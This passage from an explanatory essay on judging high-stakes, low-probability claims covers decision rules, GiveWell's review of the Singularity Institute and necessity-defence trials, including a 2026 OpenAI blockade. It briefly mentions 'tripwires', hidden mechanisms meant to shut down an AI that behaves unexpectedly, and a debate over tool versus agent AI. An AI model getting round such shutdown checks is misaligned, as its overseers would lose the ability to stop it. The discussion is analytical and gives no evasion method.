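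Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, shows that ignoring small differences can also lead someone through a series of apparent improvements back to the option they started with. If the threshold for ignoring a difference is very low, the series is very long, so the problem may rarely arise in practice. It is still a serious fault in a rule for judging which option is better.

#### Stochastic dominance

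The third rule, which Tarsney proposed in 2019, forbids any option that another option stochastically dominates and permits all the rest. Almost nobody disputes that dominated options should be rejected. One option stochastically dominates another if, for each level of success, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and for some level it gives a better chance. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, but only the first can pay $2.

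This seems too weak to guide the engineer, because neither option dominates the other. Saving 2,300 people for certain gives her a better chance of saving at least one person, while her own work gives her a better chance of saving at least a million.

Tarsney argued that this changes once people account for background uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about everything good or bad that their choice does not affect. For someone who cares about the total amount of good, those things include the lives of any beings in distant galaxies.

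His simplest example is a gamble that has a 50% chance of saving two people and a 50% chance of killing one. The alternative is to do nothing. Choose any target for the total value of the world, measured in lives. The gamble helps to reach the target if the background total falls short by no more than two and the gamble succeeds. It does harm if the background total has reached the target with less than one to spare and the gamble fails. Suppose the background is so uncertain that every interval one life wide near the target has about the same probability, *k*. The gamble then changes the chance of reaching the target by:

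0.5 × 2*k* − 0.5 × *k* = +0.5*k*

If the same is roughly true near every possible target, the gamble dominates doing nothing. Tarsney proved that, with enough background uncertainty of the right kind, whichever option has the higher expected value will come to dominate. (The probabilities of extreme background totals must not fall off too steeply.)

Options that depend on very small probabilities need much more background uncertainty to dominate. One example is a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a tiny chance of securing an astronomical number. Saving the one life helps to reach a target only when the background total falls short by one life or less. The probability of this is at most about 1/*s*, where *s* is the width of the narrowest range that has an even chance of containing the background total. The long shot therefore dominates only if its probability of success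 is more than roughly 1/*s*. Tarsney thought *s* was at least a billion lives and probably far more, so he suggested 10⁻⁹ as a conservative threshold. His rule requires people to take the long shot when its probability is above that threshold and lets them choose either option when it is below.

The 10⁻⁹ threshold applies when the alternative is saving one life. If the alternative is saving 2,300 lives, the threshold is about 2,300 times higher, or roughly 1 in 400,000. The engineer's 1 in 100,000 probably exceeds it, but the average biosecurity career does not.

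The main objection to this rule is that beings in other galaxies, whom the engineer can never affect, seem irrelevant to whether she should work on asteroids. Tarsney replied with the case of Methuselah, the only being in his universe, who can have either 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Now suppose that, whichever he chooses, a box will also give him a random number of happy or unhappy years, often more than ten thousand. The safe option no longer guarantees that he ends up with 100 happy years, and the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching any given total. Refusing the gamble now seems unreasonable, although the box has nothing to do with it.

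This is a good reply for people who judge acts by the total amount of good in the world, and Tarsney thought it also worked for anyone who gives that total some weight. It is less convincing for someone who cares about the people she can help and not about the total. The rule also gives little guidance below the threshold, where it permits either paying the mugger or refusing.

The table applies the three rules to the engineer, the average biosecurity career and the mugging. The stakes in the first two rows include 10¹⁶ future lives. The table uses the simple form of the second rule, which applies to the chance that the act makes the difference.

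| Choice | Maximise expected value | Ignore chances below one in a million | Stochastic dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction, or 2,300 lives for certain | Take the chance | Take the chance | Take the chance |
| 1 in 156 million chance of averting extinction, or 2,300 lives for certain | Take the chance | Save the 2,300 | Either |
| 10⁻³⁰ chance of securing 10⁵² lives, or keep $5 | Take the chance | Keep the $5 | Either |

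All three rules support the engineer, so she does not have to decide which is correct. Someone whose case depends on the first rule alone has a much weaker claim on other people's support, because those people can reasonably reject that rule.

### Big bang, low bar

The title of philosopher Huw Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) is his slogan for the risk management principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and deal with present harms instead.

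Price's main example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the booster seals fail, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers at the agency put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggested applying a much stricter standard to a threat to the whole species. He proposed the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit.

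He recognised that Pascal's mugging was a difficulty, since the principle could prohibit almost anything if someone claimed a big enough disaster. He thought that in practice people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. He did not think the objection applied to AI, because the probabilities people had claimed were far from tiny.

The principle is about when to take a danger seriously, and it doesn't justify giving money to whoever raised the alarm or letting that person do whatever they think necessary. Price himself quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on why different decisions need different burdens of proof. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms because a missed heart attack can kill, whereas courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

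A possible catastrophe can be worth investigating even if it is unlikely, just as chest pain can be worth testing. Suppose an investigation costs as much as saving 1,000 people, and would enable humanity to avert the danger half the time if it is real. The investigation is worth doing if the chance of extinction is above 1,000 ÷ (0.5 × 8 billion), or 1 in 4 million. Someone has to give a reason for thinking the chance is that high, which the mugger cannot do, but nobody has to admire the person who raised the alarm. Price advised decision-makers to ignore attacks on the character of people who give warnings, unless the attacks bear on the credibility of the advice. Following that advice in 2010 would have meant examining the case for AI risk even if Yudkowsky's opinion of himself was absurd.

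Funding a person takes more evidence, because the money could go to someone else working on the same danger. Suppose one applicant has a one in a million chance of averting a catastrophe and another has a one in ten million chance. The first is ten times as good a choice whether the catastrophe would kill eight thousand people or eight billion. The size of the danger can justify spending more on the field, but it doesn't help a funder choose between the applicants. For that, the funder needs evidence about each person's work and what would happen without it, though no applicant has to show that they will probably be pivotal. If the money could instead go to something that is certain to save lives, the size of the danger and the choice between the three rules both matter again. Barrett, for example, denies that fanaticism can make speculative research the better choice.

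Letting someone impose risks on others takes the most evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* raises the question of how people who think killing an innocent person is always wrong should judge an act with a minuscule risk of killing one. Forbidding every such act would rule out driving. But a driver imposes a small risk on a few people, most of whom also benefit from being able to drive, while someone who launches a dangerous rocket at an asteroid may risk everyone's life without their agreement.

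Under Price's principle, a 1 in 4 million chance that the rocket will cause extinction justifies investigating the rocket, just as the same chance of extinction justifies investigating the asteroid. The engineer therefore can't use the size of the catastrophe to lower the standard of proof for her own plan. She needs good evidence that launching is safer than not launching, and people with no stake in the project should check that evidence if there is time. She doesn't have to show that the launch will probably save the world, because a launch with a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving it and a 1 in a million chance of destroying it could be well worth the risk.

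## How funders and courts have judged such claims

Funders may have to decide whether to pay people who claim to be averting a catastrophe, and courts whether to convict them, before everyone agrees about the danger. One funder carried out a long public assessment of the Singularity Institute, the charity at the centre of the 2010 dispute. Several courts have tried people who broke the law hoping to prevent nuclear war, and one has tried a woman who broke it to stop AI development.

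### GiveWell's review of the Singularity Institute

In a post for GiveWell (2010), two months before multifoliaterose's criticisms, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. He said he could change his mind in either direction.

One of Karnofsky's difficulties came up in a conversation, published by GiveWell (2011), with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a supporter of the institute. Tallinn hoped for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it behaved in ways its makers didn't expect. He admitted that the value of such tools was hard to judge because nobody knew how far off the AI was. Karnofsky answered that this was exactly his issue. A funder can't easily tell a good tripwire design from a useless one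 if nobody knows what kind of machine it has to stop.

Karnofsky published his full review in May 2012 as *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He asked the institute for clear, correct arguments that its work was valuable and for evidence that its staff were suited to their task, not for proof that it would save the world. He thought it had provided neither the arguments nor the evidence.

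Karnofsky's main objection to the arguments concerned the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool that works out a route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought a very advanced AI could work the same way, and that the institute had hardly discussed this possibility. The institute wanted to develop a theory for building an AI that would act by itself on a mathematical description of human values. He considered any such AI extraordinarily dangerous, however carefully its designers had checked the theory, because one mistake could be fatal. He also thought the institute's picture of the future was much less likely than it sounded, because it required many specific things to all be true.

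These objections led Karnofsky to suspect that accepting the institute's arguments would increase the risk of an AI catastrophe. A developer who trusted a flawed theory of Friendliness might build an agent when they could have built a tool. In the terms used earlier, he thought *D* might well exceed *S*. He concluded that withholding money from the institute was probably better for its mission than giving it more, though he thought it should have some funding.

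#### Judging the organisation

The rest of the review was about the institute itself. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a LessWrong post about this part, quotes him as saying that discussing the institute carried some risks, because GiveWell had usually been able to share honest thoughts about charities without appearing to get personal. The institute had no results comparable to a charity's count of delivered mosquito nets, so funders had to judge it mostly by its arguments and staff.

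Karnofsky found few impressive endorsements. Supporters had mentioned the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he had seen no public statement in which either agreed with the institute's specific views. He thought the staff believed themselves unusually rational without good evidence, and had passed up chances to test this belief by achieving something outsiders would recognise as impressive. They seemed to spend much of their time writing and teaching about rationality instead of researching AI. The institute had also lost a large sum to theft.

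He rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, partly for the statistical reasons he had given in 2011. He noted that the institute's representatives rejected it too, and said that people should support the institute only if it had strong arguments and was effective. However, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he had met argued that "even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity".

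Karnofsky also answered a version of the uniqueness claim. Some donors reasoned that they should support the institute because they cared most about existential risk and only the institute was working on the AI part of it. He replied that they could save the money until a better organisation appeared. Suppose the only existing charity produces one unit of risk reduction per dollar, and there is a one in five chance that another, ten times as good, will open within a few years. A dollar saved until then buys an average of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.8 units, provided that the danger doesn't arrive first. Being the only group working on a problem therefore doesn't make a charity the best use of the money.

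He said that many things could change his mind about the institute. For example, clear public statements from Thiel and Kurzweil endorsing its arguments about Friendliness would have changed his view somewhat. A persuasive case that advanced AI could not work as a tool would have removed one of his main objections.

#### The institute's reply and the later grants

Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently become the institute's executive director, read a draft and largely agreed with it. He said Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially those about past organisational competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour because it made improvement more likely. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser added that the institute was already making comprehensive changes, and gave a fuller answer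 in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*.

In a separate reply about tools, Yudkowsky argued that an AI that only recommended plans would still need some standard for choosing among them, and that people might be unable to tell whether a complicated plan was safe. Companies have since built both chatbots that mostly answer questions and agents that act for their users, so each side can claim some support.

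Karnofsky kept asking for specifics. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a meeting with the leaders of the institute, by then called MIRI, at which he asked who was doing what, and "What exactly is Paul doing?" Paul Christiano was then working on the mathematics of how a system could reason about its own beliefs. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and which Karnofsky later led, had begun looking for ways to spend much larger sums.

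Open Philanthropy gave MIRI its first grant, of $500,000, in 2016, despite strong reservations about MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had reviewed several MIRI papers and were mostly unconvinced that the work would reduce the risk from AI. Open Philanthropy also gave weight to MIRI's early role in drawing attention to the problem and to the possibility that its own evaluation was mistaken.

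In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. The main new evidence was a respected machine-learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical, but it now saw a reasonable case that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, partly because the research was so different from other AI safety work.

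The favourable review was stronger evidence than another admirer's praise would have been, because the reviewer had judged a particular piece of work and had a reputation outside MIRI's circle. It was still only one opinion, and logical induction could be excellent mathematics without making AI any safer. In 2019 and 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended further grants, the last for $7.7 million over two years. A committee of people from the effective altruism movement set the amounts. Their judgement was probably less independent than the outside reviewer's, since many people in that movement had learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky and his colleagues.

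Open Philanthropy could have made any of these grants without believing that MIRI was averting a catastrophe. A funder can support ten projects that each have a 5% chance of proving very valuable, expecting most to fail. If one succeeds, that doesn't mean the funder was wrong to doubt it.

### The necessity defence

A court can't hedge like this, because it has to convict or acquit a particular person for a particular act. Under the necessity defence, the defendant admits the act but says it prevented a greater harm. Suppose the asteroid engineer discovers late at night that a spacecraft will miss its target. The last chance to send a correction is in ten minutes, the control room is locked, and nobody answers the telephone. She breaks down the door and sends the correction.

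The wording of the defence varies between jurisdictions, but the engineer would usually have to meet four conditions:

- **Imminent danger.** The harm was about to happen, or the last chance to prevent it was about to pass. She had ten minutes.
- **A reasonable expectation of averting it.** She had good grounds to think that breaking in would lead directly to the correction.
- **No lawful alternative.** She had tried the telephone, and there was no time to find a key.
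- **A greater harm avoided than caused.** A broken door is a small price for preventing an impact.

Courts generally judge these conditions by what a reasonable person would have believed at the time. If an automatic system had already sent the correction and she could not have known, she might still be acquitted, although her act made no difference. So a successful plea of necessity doesn't show that an act was pivotal. It doesn't prove the uniqueness claim either. The third condition concerns the defendant's other options, and someone else might have broken down the door a minute later.

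The burden of proof varies. In California, the defendant has to show that the conditions were more likely than not met. In New York, once there is enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. If jurors in both states thought there was a 30% chance that a defendant's plea was sound, those in California should convict and those in New York should acquit. Many judges also refuse to put the defence to a jury at all unless the defendant can offer some evidence for every condition. (The earlier question of whether someone who intervenes should first have to prove the intervention safe is about how people ought to act, and these rules don't answer it.)

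### The Trident case in Scotland

In June 1999, Angie Zelter and two other women boarded a floating laboratory on Loch Goil in Scotland and destroyed its equipment. The laboratory supported Britain's Trident submarines, which carry nuclear missiles. The women admitted what they had done and said they were preventing a crime under international law.

In the Law Society of Scotland's *Jumping the gun*, the women's lawyer recalled telling the trial judge, Sheriff Margaret Gimblett, that "hopes, dreams and even sincere beliefs" were no basis for a defence. He was distinguishing his case from that of another protester, Helen John, whose appeal the High Court had considered in *John v Donnelly* (1999). He proposed to use expert witnesses to show that the women had understood the facts and the law correctly.

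The prosecution called no evidence in reply, and Sheriff Gimblett ordered the jury to acquit. According to Scottish CND, an anti-nuclear group, she accepted that the women's view was reasonable and found no criminal intent, because they sincerely believed they were preventing a greater crime. She therefore gave sincerity more weight than the women's own lawyer did.

The Lord Advocate, the government's chief law officer in Scotland, then asked the country's highest criminal court to clarify the law for future cases. The acquittals would stand whatever it decided. In a document that Trident Ploughshares put online as *Note of Argument for the Petitioner*, the prosecution argued that deliberately damaging someone else's property is a complete crime unless necessity excuses it.

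In *Lord Advocate's Reference (No. 1 of 2000)*, the High Court of Justiciary considered four questions (summarised in Peace Magazine's *Listening to the Lord Advocate's Reference*): whether a trial could hear evidence on the content of international law, whether international law entitles a private person to damage property because they object to Britain's nuclear weapons, whether believing that an act is justified is a defence, and whether there is a general defence of committing one offence to stop another. Peace Magazine's *The Lord Advocate's Reference* reports that the court answered no to all four in March 2001.

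Scots law allowed a defence of necessity, but only where someone faced an immediate danger of death or serious injury, had no real alternative, and did something with a reasonable prospect of removing the danger. The judges accepted that the people in danger could be a long way from the damaged property, so the global reach of nuclear weapons did not rule out the defence. It failed because the danger was not immediate. The women had planned their raid as part of a long campaign, and no nuclear attack was about to begin.

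It would probably have failed on the prospect of success as well. The submarines could still sail and fire without the laboratory's computers, and the navy could replace them. The raid could have prevented a nuclear war only by leading the government to give up Trident, or at least by delaying some essential work until a crisis had passed.

The High Court did not decide how dangerous Trident was, so its ruling is not evidence that nuclear deterrence is safe. Charles Moxley, an American lawyer who thought the ruling was wrong, noted in Disarmament Diplomacy that the judges did not see it as their role to make factual findings about Trident or deterrence. The judges added that if the prosecution had objected to their considering Trident's legality, they would probably have agreed that the question was for the government.

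### The American rule on indirect protest

A federal appeals court in the western United States went further in *United States v. Schoon* (1991). About thirty people had entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, splashed fake blood and disrupted its work to protest American involvement in El Salvador's civil war. They argued they were trying to prevent killings there. The trial judge did not let them use the necessity defence, because the danger was not immediate, the protest would not stop the killings, and they had lawful alternatives.

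The appeals court agreed, and held that the defence could never succeed for "indirect" civil disobedience, in which people break a law that is not the thing they are protesting. It gave three reasons. The existence of a policy that Congress had lawfully adopted could not count as a harm under the defence. The protest alone was unlikely to stop the policy, because someone else would have to decide to change it. And people could always petition Congress, even if Congress was unlikely to listen.

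Before the tax-office case, the same court had rejected a similar plea in a case that did concern nuclear weapons, *United States v. Dorrell* (1985). The defendant had entered an air force base and damaged government property to protest against the MX nuclear missile. His plea failed because he had lawful ways of opposing the missile and could not reasonably expect his act to stop it.

The court's second reason in *Schoon* is particularly relevant to claims about saving the world. Petrov's report went to people who were deciding at that moment whether to treat the warning as real. A protest has to influence public opinion, then politicians, then policy, and people may do nothing at any stage. Those people also hear from many other campaigners, so it is hard to attribute a later change to one protest.

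The third reason is weaker than it sounds, because petitioning Congress isn't much of an alternative to protest if the catastrophe will happen next week. If courts always counted political action as an adequate alternative, they could in principle convict someone who was right about the danger and had no time to persuade anybody. The imminence requirement already excludes most protests without assuming that politics always works in time.

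### A blockade at OpenAI

In June 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, of trespassing and other minor offences at the headquarters of the AI company OpenAI. The SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026) reports that members of Stop AI had chained and padlocked the front door on 22 February 2025 and sat in front of it. It and CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) both report that police told them they could continue protesting a few feet away on the public pavement. The protesters refused to move, and somebody cut the chains.

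Before the trial, Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that Kaufmyn's lawyer would argue necessity. The lawyer had subpoenaed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whose remark that the worst outcome of AI could be "lights out for all of us" Kaufmyn gave as one of her reasons for the blockade. The court quashed the subpoena. The AI researcher Stuart Russell did testify for her. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reports that he wanted developers to give rigorous guarantees of safety. (That spring, a federal judge had told lawyers in Elon Musk's civil lawsuit against OpenAI that Russell could not discuss extinction there, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).)

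ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reports that the jury was not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law. The defendant went to jail in August. ynet gives her sentence as 14 days, while IBTimes UK gives it as seven.

Juries do not normally give reasons for a guilty verdict, and none of the published reports identifies which condition Kaufmyn's plea failed to meet. The facts suggest that at least three would have been hard to meet. Nobody had shown that a catastrophe was about to happen that Saturday. The police had offered her a lawful place to protest within sight of the door. A chain that could be cut the same day was unlikely to affect whether OpenAI ever built a dangerous AI. Even a month-long blockade might have delayed the danger by only a month, unless somebody used the time to make AI safer or ban it.

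*Schoon* did not decide her case, because she was on trial in a state court under California law. Some of its reasoning also applies less well to her than to the protesters in Tucson. They had occupied an office that had no part in the war, whereas she had blocked the door of a company building the technology she feared. She was also opposing a private company's decisions, which no legislature had adopted as policy.

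But her protest was indirect in the court's sense, because she did not object to the law against trespassing. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, told reporters that she could go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk", according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta*. Parks disobeyed the segregation rules she thought unjust, and her protest did not depend on a forecast or on preventing a disaster.

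### How the two standards differ

GiveWell and the courts asked some of the same questions, such as whether the act was likely to work and whether a better option existed, but they treated the answers very differently.

| | Funder | Court hearing a necessity plea |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to pay for future work | Whether to punish a past act |
| Small chance of preventing a huge harm | Can be enough | Usually not enough |
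| Danger decades away | Can be a reason to start now | Usually defeats the plea |
| What counts as an alternative | Other projects, or saving the money | Anything lawful that the defendant could have done |
| Sincere belief | Little weight | Often required, but never enough |
| If new evidence appears | Can fund the applicant next year | Can reopen a case only in limited circumstances |

Funders and courts differ most in how they treat small probabilities. A funder could reasonably pay for work like the asteroid engineer's, which has a one in 100,000 chance of averting extinction. A court would reject a plea of necessity based on the same chance, because the defendant could not reasonably have expected the act to work. If judges multiplied the chance of success by the number of lives at stake, anyone could excuse a burglary by naming a large enough catastrophe, as Pascal's mugger does. A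 refused applicant also loses only money they had no right to, whereas an acquittal on these grounds would lead other people to believe that they may impose similar harms without asking anyone.

So the same person could deserve both a grant and a conviction. If Kaufmyn had spent the day writing to legislators about AI, a funder might have thought it worth trying despite the low odds, and no court would have been involved.

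Guilty verdicts in such cases are very weak evidence about whether the danger is real. If juries would convict 95% of people who chain an AI company's door when the danger is real, and 98% when it is not, a conviction is only about 1.03 times as likely when the danger is imaginary as when it is real. A funder's refusal can be better evidence if the funder has examined the arguments, as Karnofsky did, but it may reflect only doubts about the applicant's management. In 2010 he already thought the risks from AI were enormous, and he still advised donors to keep their money.
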